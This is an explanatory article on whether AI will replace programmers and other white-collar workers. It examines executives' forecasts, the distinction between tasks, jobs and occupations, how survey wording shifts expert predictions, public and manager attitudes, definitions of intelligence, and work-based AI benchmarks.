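# Will AI replace programmers and other workers? How the question is framed and why the framing matters

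## What does it mean to say that AI will replace programmers?

In the early 2020s, artificial intelligence (AI) systems trained on large amounts of text and code learned to write code, and by 2026 many professional programmers had stopped typing most of their code themselves. Economists, company heads and programmers disagree about what this will do to employment. Some expect AI to take over programming soon and most other office work after it, while others expect the work to change but the number of programmers to hold steady or even grow. Because AI is most capable and most used in programming, both sides treat programmers as a preview of what will happen to lawyers, accountants and other white-collar workers. They disagree partly because people use the word "replace" to mean several different things.

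### Three predictions

The most quoted forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Paraphrasing an interview with him, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025) that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. This describes a possible loss of half of entry-level jobs, not half of all white-collar jobs. Later versions are more definite. In the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI*, Amodei is quoted as telling Fox News that "Entry-level jobs will be replaced by AI systems".

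Amodei's position has also changed, as *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) shows. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent, which grows to fill their time, and they become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The phrase "Amodei's prediction" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which statement is meant.

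In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He said of the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest (The Decoder, *Microsoft AI CEO*). Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, reported the same interview under a headline about "all white-collar work". Four months later, Suleyman protested on a podcast that he had said "tasks" and "that does not mean jobs" (CXM, 2026, *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction that AI Will Displace White Collar Jobs*). Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, treated this as a retreat. There is some support for both readings. Suleyman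 did say "tasks" in February, but his examples in June were drafting emails, making slides and routine administration, which are far less than "most, if not all" of what a lawyer does.

Matt Shumer, head of the small AI company OthersideAI, published the third prediction on 9 February 2026 in a post titled "Something Big is Happening". *Will AI replace coders* (Vredenburgh and Wong, 2026) quotes him as calling software engineers "the first domino". The abridged version that Fortune ran two days later, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), omits the phrase but keeps the idea that tech workers have watched AI overtake them and that law, finance, medicine and other fields come next. As evidence, Shumer cites his own experience, writing "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job". He also replaces Amodei's "could" with "will". Marcus objected in *About that Matt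 Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that the post contained no actual data.

### Five things "replace" can mean

Suleyman's defence rests on a distinction that labour economists also use. A task is one piece of work with its own result, such as writing a test or answering a customer. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An occupation is a group of similar jobs as official statistics count them, for example "software developers". Automation happens when a machine does a task that a person used to do. The same machine can also be a complement, making the person's remaining work more valuable rather than replacing it. Displacement happens when somebody loses a job, or is never hired for one, because a machine does the work. People who are never hired matter here because, in the Axios scenario, companies stop opening new posts and refilling old ones well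 before they dismiss anybody.

Employers hire for jobs, and automation arrives task by task. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* builds its reply to Amodei on this gap, charging that his forecast "confuses task automation with the extinction of jobs". With the terms in place, the claim that AI will replace programmers comes apart into five:

1. AI does some of the tasks. Suleyman's February sentence is a strong version of this, with "most" in place of "some".
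2. The same output takes fewer people. Amodei's remark of May 2026 implies it: if each programmer produces ten times as much, a company that wants no more software than before needs a tenth of the staff.
3. Fewer people work in the occupation in total. Amodei's 2025 forecast belongs here, applied to the entry level of many occupations at once.
4. The occupation disappears. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, thought the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of the year.
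5. The economy no longer needs human labour in general. Amodei's "general labor substitute" leans this way, and so does Shumer, who calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work" and expects robots to take over physical work eventually.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. If cheaper software leads customers to buy much more of it, the industry can hire more people even as each product needs fewer. Automation rarely eliminates whole occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, note that it eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, the elevator operator. Telegraph operators disappeared too, but because people stopped sending telegrams. A title can also disappear while the work continues under another name, so the prediction about the title "software engineer" could come true without anybody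 losing a job.

"Programmer" is ambiguous. US statistics separate computer programmers, who mostly turn other people's specifications into code, from software engineers or developers, who also help decide what gets built and how it runs. Computer programmers earn less than developers, and their numbers have been falling since long before coding agents. People commonly call both groups programmers, so a forecast that is plausible for the narrow occupation can be quite wrong for the broad one.

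### What a programmer's week contains

How far automating some tasks leads to the other four claims depends on what else fills the week. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding, depending on the study. The review's own data on 6,000 developers at Microsoft fitted that picture. The spread is wide partly because the studies looked at different people and drew the line around "coding" differently, but even at the top of the range a large part of the week goes to something else. A developer

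- talks to users, managers and colleagues about what the software should do, and writes that down precisely enough to build from;
- plans the work and chooses a design;
- reads existing code, much of it by other people;
- traces faults to their cause;
- tests changes, and reviews those of colleagues;
- fits new parts into the running system, releases them and keeps them working;
- answers for the result when something breaks.

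Narayanan and Kapoor sort all this into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI has compressed only the executing. They think people remain the bottleneck in specifying what to build, in verifying and being accountable for it, and in the deep understanding that both require. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, agrees with much of their essay, but Willison (2026) reports that AI also helps him decide and verify, and that his own contribution is now understanding the problem and the solution. AI can therefore reach parts of the week that look safe. Shumer says that his technical work is over, but he also describes telling the AI what to build and trying out the finished app, so he still decides and checks.

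The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) suggests that predictions of this kind underestimate what other people's jobs involve. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory found no job in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, in which Claude handles every task. This finding concerns what Claude does in practice, so it doesn't rule out a later model handling all of a job's tasks.

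A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task in many steps with little supervision. It takes a request in plain English, reads the existing code, writes changes, runs the program and corrects errors. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The improvement was visible by the start of the year. Perry Metzger, who has programmed since the 1970s, told Metz (2026), in *A.I. Isn't Coming for Every White-Collar Job. At Least Not Yet*, that he and a partner had built an online word processor in two days with Codex, OpenAI's agent, and that it would have taken at least two months by hand. He added that the agent needs close watching and that he had to devise ways of testing its code. Narayanan and Kapoor cite recorded sessions in which only 44 percent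 of the code that agents produced survived into what developers saved. Those developers had volunteered to be recorded, and agents have improved since, so the figure may be too high or too low for programmers now. People who use agents on important software still spend much of their working day supervising them.

A hypothetical example shows how these facts fit together. Ten developers maintain appointment software for dental clinics. Each works 40 hours a week, so the team has 400 hours, and it spends 120 of them (30 percent) writing code and tests. The team then adopts coding agents, which cut the writing time to 20 hours a week. The table shows two possible outcomes for the same amount of finished software.

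| Hours per week | Before agents | Agents, heavy checking | Agents, light checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code and tests | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| Reading and checking code | 60 | 160 | 80 |
| Everything else | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Total | 400 | 400 | 320 |
| Developers needed | 10 | 10 | 8 |

When the AI's code needs heavy checking, AI has still taken over five sixths of the writing, and a newspaper could truthfully report that machines now write most of the team's code. But only the claim about tasks is true. The same output still takes ten people, nobody has lost a job, the occupation exists as before, and the clinics still employ dentists.

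With light checking, eight people can produce the same output, and the claims about tasks and output are both true, but the company may still keep all ten. If the clinics have been asking for automatic reminders and insurance forms, the ten developers can now deliver a quarter more software than before, and somebody will pay for it. If the clinics want nothing more, two developers leave or the company hires two fewer graduates. That is displacement, but total employment in the occupation falls only if other companies do not hire developers they could not afford before. Even then, this team still has eight developers and the occupation still exists.

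### From capability to work, and from coding to everything else

A test of an agent's coding ability doesn't show which column a real team is in. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, and Lauren Wong, who manages the commercial virtual-reality business at Meta, focused on this kind of gap in their March 2026 reply to Shumer and similar writers. They accept that AI is heavily disrupting coders' jobs, but they object to inferring what will happen to work from what a model can do, and what will happen to jobs in general from what happens to coding jobs.

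Vredenburgh and Wong use the history of virtual reality to question the inference from what AI can do to how work will change. Technology leaders promoted virtual reality as the next computing platform and invested in it for years, yet companies adopted it mainly for training and design in a few industries, such as education and manufacturing. The headsets were costly and uncomfortable, but Vredenburgh and Wong blame much of the limited uptake on ordinary business obstacles: products that solved no pressing problem, uncertain returns, poor fit with existing systems and unprepared staff. The parallel with programming is weak because programmers adopted coding agents very quickly. In software, the gap between capability and results appears after adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, in which agents led to eight times as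 many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases of finished software. Releases are a crude measure, since one can contain more than another, but so large a difference is hard to explain unless something other than writing code was holding the work back.

Vredenburgh and Wong also look at the tests that forecasters rely on. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every six months. GDPval, a test by OpenAI, asked experts to compare AI work with human work on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The experts preferred GPT-5's work about 40 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1's about 50 percent, and newer models have since scored higher than both. Vredenburgh and Wong call the result weak evidence, because each comparison covers a single task attempted once. A higher score would strengthen the claim about tasks but still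 leave open what happens to the rest of the job.

Shumer's main argument moves from coding to jobs in general. Defector's *Something Of Moderate Size And Importance Is Happening* quotes him saying that AI companies focused on code first because code helps them build better AI, and that now "they're moving on to everything else". The Defector piece, by a scientist who works on AI at a large company, replies that models are good at code because code is easy to train on. Examples are plentiful, and a computer can check at once whether a program gives the right answer and how fast it runs, so developers can repeatedly reward a model for improving. Nobody can score a legal brief that way. The difference is real, but other work can still be scored with more effort. GDPval's experts ranked work from 44 occupations, and, as Metz points out, agents that began with code already operate spreadsheets,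 calendars and email. To justify the step from coding to jobs in general, Vredenburgh and Wong ask for evidence of what AI does to work in other sectors and an economic model that carries those effects up to the whole economy, neither of which Shumer's post contains.

Optimists also generalise from programmers to other workers. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if AI has not caused mass layoffs in software, where few regulations limit its use, most other professions are probably even safer. That is sensible for medicine or law, where licensing and liability slow adoption. It is much less convincing for call centres, where few such rules apply and much of the work is routine. CXM reports that the chief executive of Verizon, the American telephone company, expects AI to replace "a large percentage" of its customer service work.

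## Does the wording of the question change the answers?

Suleyman protested that he had said "tasks" and not "jobs", and a similar switch of words has moved an expert forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in 2025, reports what was then the largest survey of its kind. In October 2023, it questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. By random assignment, 1,714 of them answered a question about tasks and 774 answered one about occupations. The combined answers gave machines an even chance of reaching the milestone by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

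### Every task or every occupation

The two milestones have nearly the same definition. The tasks milestone, which the survey team called high-level machine intelligence, arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The occupations milestone, full automation of labour, arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines can do it better and more cheaply than people. The team told both groups to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether it would be adopted.

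Since an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. If a machine were better than people at writing the dental clinics' software, checking it, talking to the clinics and repairing faults, it could do all of the ten developers' work more cheaply. Grace and colleagues therefore found the gap surprising. It had also appeared in both earlier rounds of the survey.

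| Survey round | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Because the researchers were randomly assigned to the two sets of questions, differences between the groups can hardly explain a gap this large. Something in the questions produced it, but they differed in more than one word. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, the occupations group had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added two more possibilities: the word "occupations", but not "tasks", may have made respondents think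 of physical work, or respondents may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. The team does not know which explanation is right.

The warm-up questions seem a likelier cause of the gap than the line about disruption. Someone who has just imagined a machine replacing a surgeon has had to think about hands, patients and emergencies, which the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Disruption would have to set science back by most of a century to explain the whole gap. Neither explanation has been tested separately, so the 69-year gap reflects the effect of a whole block of questions rather than a single noun.

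In this block, respondents also named occupations they expected to be among the last to be automated. When Grace and colleagues sorted the answers, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91. Shumer, by contrast, later called software engineers the first domino. But the survey category is broad, and many respondents may have had AI researchers in mind, since they had just answered a question about them.

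The same survey contains a cleaner test of wording. Half the respondents received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that machines would reach the milestone by each one. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and gave a year for each. Both halves saw the same milestone and definition. For the tasks question, the forecast reached a 50 percent chance after 34 years among people given dates and after 17 years among people given probabilities. Fixed dates also led to later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. The researchers do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to produce the well-known 2047 forecast.

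None of these dates is a usable forecast now. The date for tasks moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the respondents answered before coding agents came into everyday use. In every round, though, researchers expected machines to master all tasks long before they mastered all occupations.

### Surveys that fix the milestone first

One remedy is to define the milestone precisely, so that respondents have less to interpret for themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.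 The system must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Other people define the term quite differently.

In April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. Because these dates assume that the milestone arrives this century, they don't confirm the 2023 survey's answer about tasks, although they resemble it. Including the experts' 20 percent chance that it doesn't arrive by 2100 moves the year by which they think it is as likely as not to roughly 2057. The 2026 milestone is also easier in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, although it sets a higher standard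 of human performance. A careful definition makes answers easier to interpret without making those of different groups consistent.

The panel, known as LEAP, also asked respondents to predict whether more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed, rather than whether one would exist. A similar question had already caused a problem in the panel's first report, in 2025, where the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts hadn't been asked for that chance. They had been asked what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" and "moderate" as the best description of the world.

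The report had confused three quantities: the chance that progress is rapid, the chance that most of the panel will call it rapid, and the share of the panel that will do so. An expected share of panel members is not a probability of rapid progress, just as a candidate who expects 55 percent of the vote does not have a 55 percent chance of winning. The panel can also be wrong, which distorts the answers further. In titotal's example, a respondent gives rapid progress a 23 percent chance. She thinks the panel would recognise it 90 percent of the time, and would wrongly announce it 20 percent of the time if progress were slower. Her chance that the panel says "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 percent, although she still gives rapid progress itself a 23 percent chance.

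The institute corrected the text, which now gives 23 percent as the expected share of panel members. Its researchers defended the design by arguing that a prediction about the panel can be scored in 2030, unlike a private opinion about "rapid progress". They also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. Both points are fair, and titotal accepted that the rest of the report stood. Correcting the text can't fix the 23 percent figure itself, though, because one superforecaster admitted misreading the three-and-a-half-page question, and others probably did too. titotal proposes asking people directly what they believe and then adding a question that can be scored.

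For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030 and gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match to reality. They then forecast the economy, first without assuming any of the descriptions and then assuming each one in turn. The descriptions covered what AI could do, not how widely it was used, and an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The main measure of employment was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 percent in January 2025.

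| Economists' answers | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do in freelance software work by 2030 | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all of the jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance engineer |
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Participation in 2030 (median forecast) | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Participation in 2050 (median forecast) | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

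The economists expected participation to fall even with slow progress, mainly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues used the slow scenario as a baseline to estimate AI's share of the decline. Participation drops 7 points from its early 2026 level of 62 percent in the rapid scenario and 2.8 points in the slow one. The 4.2-point difference, applied to about 270 million adults, comes to 11 million people, which the researchers round down to 10 million lost jobs by 2050. They caution that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too. The participation rate also doesn't capture all displacement, because a programmer who loses a job and finds a worse one, or is still looking, remains in the labour force.

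Even in the rapid scenario, where AI beats every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, the median economist expected white-collar occupations to keep about a fifth of the labour force in 2050, as they do now. AI experts expected 18 percent and superforecasters 16. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, puts the economists' unemployment forecast for that scenario at 6 percent, far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei thought possible. These figures are medians, and the forecasts are very uncertain. The economists' typical range for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 45.5 to 61 percent.

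Fixing the scenario first allowed the researchers to ask why experts disagree. They found that most of the disagreement about 2050 is over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less is over how quickly such AI will arrive. Two economists can give the same date for AI that outperforms programmers while their job forecasts still differ by tens of millions of workers, so a survey question about the date alone misses most of their disagreement.

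The choice of scenarios can also influence the answers. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the panel's error, objected in the comments on titotal's post that even the panel's "slow" scenario was ambitious, with household robots that can load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less had no option that fitted them. This complaint is reasonable for robots but no longer holds up well for software, since coding agents have already reached roughly the level that the slow scenario in the economists' survey sets for 2030.

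### Replacing people or assisting them

Members of the public rarely give dates, so researchers usually vary how they describe AI to people and measure their attitudes. Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs, whose results the University of Vienna announced in 2026, began with survey data from more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most of those countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates, and people who held it were less satisfied with democracy. But their discontent could have made them more pessimistic about AI, so the team ran two experiments, in the UK and the US, in which people read about a future where AI either replaces human labour or creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to take part in political debate about AI.

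The experiments show that the description alone can shift political attitudes, at least for a while. The university's announcement reports the differences as significant but does not give their size. Each description is one-sided, so comparing them cannot show whether talk of replacement lowered trust or talk of new jobs raised it.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations for *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). About 94 percent of respondents favoured using AI to assist human workers, but the public supported having AI do the work instead in only about 30 percent of occupations. The first figure is a share of people and the second a share of occupations, so they can't be subtracted, but the preference for assistance is clear. Support for automation rose to 58 percent of occupations when respondents imagined an AI that outperformed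 people at lower cost. For about 12 percent of occupations, including funeral directors, athletes and artists, many respondents found automation morally repugnant however well the AI performed.

Friis and Riley changed the facts that respondents were to assume, and people reasonably changed their answers, so the rise from 30 to 58 percent is not a framing effect. Still, a poll on whether AI "should" take over a job is hard to interpret unless the pollster specifies how good and how cheap the AI is. Respondents might also have been less willing to accept automation if they had been judging their own occupations.

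Framing can also affect the managers who decide whether a workplace adopts AI. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed about 2,000 American and British managers one of three two-minute videos. One presented evidence that AI raises productivity, one presented evidence that it displaces workers, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies. The displacement video reduced managers' intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. This means about two in three managers who saw it scored below the control group's average, compared with the one in two expected if the video had no effect.

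After watching the video, managers planned to cut back on both AI purchases and hiring, though if they had simply believed it, they might have planned to buy more AI and hire fewer people. Their staffing intentions fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and fell more among those who had expected to hire. Merritt and colleagues interpret this as a retreat to the status quo. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most of the managers were already optimistic about AI. Before seeing any video, more than half expected AI to make workers more productive and only 13 percent expected it to displace them. The videos differed in evidence as well as tone, so the experiment measures the effect of a selective account of AI more than the effect of wording. It also measures intentions a few minutes after a video, and managers may act differently once they have a budget to meet.

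Changing the forecast's date had far less effect than changing the story. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. People who read a forecast predicted automation somewhat sooner, but their views on retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn" and suggest that the 2060 forecast may have had more effect because people found it more believable than the nearer dates.

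These experiments measured different things in different years, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that people respond more to being told what AI will do to workers than to a forecast of when. It also helps explain why experts' predicted dates are so unstable. Researchers asked when every occupation will be automated have no experience to draw on, so their answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. A worker judging the risk of losing a particular job knows the job, the employer and what AI can already do in it.

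### What workers fear

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. From the second wave on, they asked workers for the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20 percent, with 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among the others. In 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within one year at 13 percent. Over two years that would come to about 24 percent, so the estimate for AI alone is nearly as high as the earlier estimate for all causes combined.

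The average estimate, a one in five chance of displacement, gives a misleading picture of the typical worker. Among those who do not use AI at work, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent, and a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up.

Workers who use AI more are more afraid of it. Ten extra hours of use a week are associated with a 3.2 percentage point increase in the estimated risk, even among people in the same broad occupation and demographic group. Workers with above-median fear more often use AI for programming, mathematics and technology design, while less worried workers more often use it for writing. Hartley and colleagues infer that people who see AI do the core of their job learn that it could replace them. But workers who already fear for their jobs may be using AI more to keep up, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from a survey taken at one point in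 time.

Hartley and colleagues then compared occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, before and after the technology spread. They found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or layoffs, and concluded that the fears "are not borne out". That is a fair description of layoffs and vacancies so far, but it is too early to judge the workers' forecasts. Before March 2026 the researchers asked only people who used AI at work about job loss, so everyone else's answers cover a period that ends in March 2028.

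## Must intelligence be defined before job loss can be forecast?

People who have watched AI learn to program often conclude that it can do every other desk job too. Vredenburgh and Wong summarize the reasoning as "if AI can write code, surely it can do anything requiring intelligence". The argument is that programming takes intelligence, so an AI that can program has intelligence and can therefore do law, accounting and analysis, which also take intelligence.

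This argument works only if "intelligence" means the same thing at every step. Playing chess well takes intelligence in a person, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but its skill at chess did not enable it to do accounting. Inferring one ability from another is more reasonable with people, because psychologists have long found that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A good programmer who retrains as an accountant will probably manage. A machine's abilities may not go together in the same way, and whether they do depends partly on what counts as intelligence.

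### What people mean by intelligence

The British mathematician Alan Turing avoided defining intelligence. In 1950 he dismissed the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and proposed a test instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test covers only conversation, so a machine could pass it and still be unable to find a bug in a program.

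Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would fit any machine. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect to earn there. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. Simpler environments therefore count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 20.

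Nobody can compute K exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a version of the measure that a computer can run. They argued that researchers cannot reliably measure progress towards general AI without a more precise definition of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the formula's preference for simple environments. That preference makes the formula a poor guide to jobs. A dental clinic, with its patients, staff and insurers, would take a very long program to describe, so success there would add almost nothing to an agent's score.

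François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at almost any task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. On this view, a model that learned to program from billions of lines of code might do badly in a job with few examples to learn from.

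Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure this kind of learning. In the third version, an AI must explore unfamiliar games and work out the rules and goals without instructions. Every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test was launched (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with OpenAI software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of levels. These results weaken the objection that AI is good only at what it has practised. But the games respond to every move, and in many jobs people wait months to learn whether a decision was right.

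OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides psychologists' model of human abilities, built from a century of test results, into ten areas such as reasoning, memory and vision, each worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

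The founders of Google DeepMind also use AGI in a cognitive sense. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the 2007 definition, now uses "minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the kinds of mental task that people can typically do. Demis Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that in 2026 he expected it within two to three years. He also proposed an "Einstein test", in which an AI that knew only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity, an ability that accountants do not need for their work.

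Adopting OpenAI's definition settles most of the question in advance, because anyone who predicts AGI in that sense has also predicted that machines will do most paid work better than people. Whether those machines replace workers then depends on their cost, how fast companies adopt them and whether customers still want a person. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which is also based on work, allows the system to cost up to five times as much as human labour, for example, and at that price few employers would save money by buying it.

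If intelligence is defined by cognitive abilities, the claim that AI will replace workers needs its own evidence. Hendrycks and colleagues write that their score does not directly predict automation. An AI with full marks for everything except hearing would score 90, and so would one with full marks for everything except long-term memory. The first could do nearly all of a developer's work by text, but the second would forget each night what it had learned about the company's software, unless it kept good notes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether an AI qualifies if it performs only when prompted, and an AI that needs a person to prompt it at every step has not replaced that person.

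### What an employer needs to know

A forecaster can predict job loss in a single occupation without defining intelligence, by asking how well and how cheaply a machine does each task. Push buttons, for example, put elevator operators out of work without anyone having to decide whether the buttons were intelligent. Measures of exposure to AI also start from a list of an occupation's tasks.

Estimating how much time an AI saves on a task does not require a definition of intelligence. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, an AI does it acceptably with probability p, and checking the AI's work takes r hours. If the person redoes every failure, the expected human time is r + (1 − p) × h, which is less than h whenever r is less than p × h. For a seven-hour task with an hour of checking, the AI saves time if it succeeds more than one time in seven. If it succeeds half the time, the expected human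 time falls from 7 hours to 4.5. Adding the price of running the AI turns this into a comparison of costs. The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure, and it applies to one task at a time.

This approach works for tasks that somebody has tested. Forecasting untested work, or the abilities of next year's models, requires some idea of what programming has in common with other jobs, but that idea can be much narrower than a definition of intelligence. One such idea, which extends Defector's explanation of why models are good at code, is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer. If that is right, progress should be quick in mathematics and bookkeeping and slow in deciding which product to build. If AI is instead gaining general intelligence, it should progress in all of them.

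### Measuring the work itself

Researchers have built several tests from real work, and the results let us compare these two ideas.

| | GDPval | METR's time horizons | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work tested | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Freelance projects, mostly design, audio and video |
| Human time per task | 7 hours on average | Minutes to many hours | 29 hours on average |
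| Score in 2025 | 47.6% as good as an expert's work or better | About 2 hours 17 minutes | 2.5% of projects acceptable |
| Latest score | 74% (February 2026) | About one working week (November 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mainly on a computer in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts judged the results without being told which ones came from an AI.

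GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74 percent, which includes 14 points of ties, comes from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do these jobs from start to finish, because each task comes with clear instructions and all the files it needs. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the models did worse with less context. They also left out tasks that depend on talking to people, on a company's own software or on unwritten knowledge, and such tasks fill much of a developer's week. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change office work the way coding agents changed programming, with less time spent producing and more spent delegating and checking.

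*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's method of measuring AI in units of human time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the time people needed. The AI's "time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

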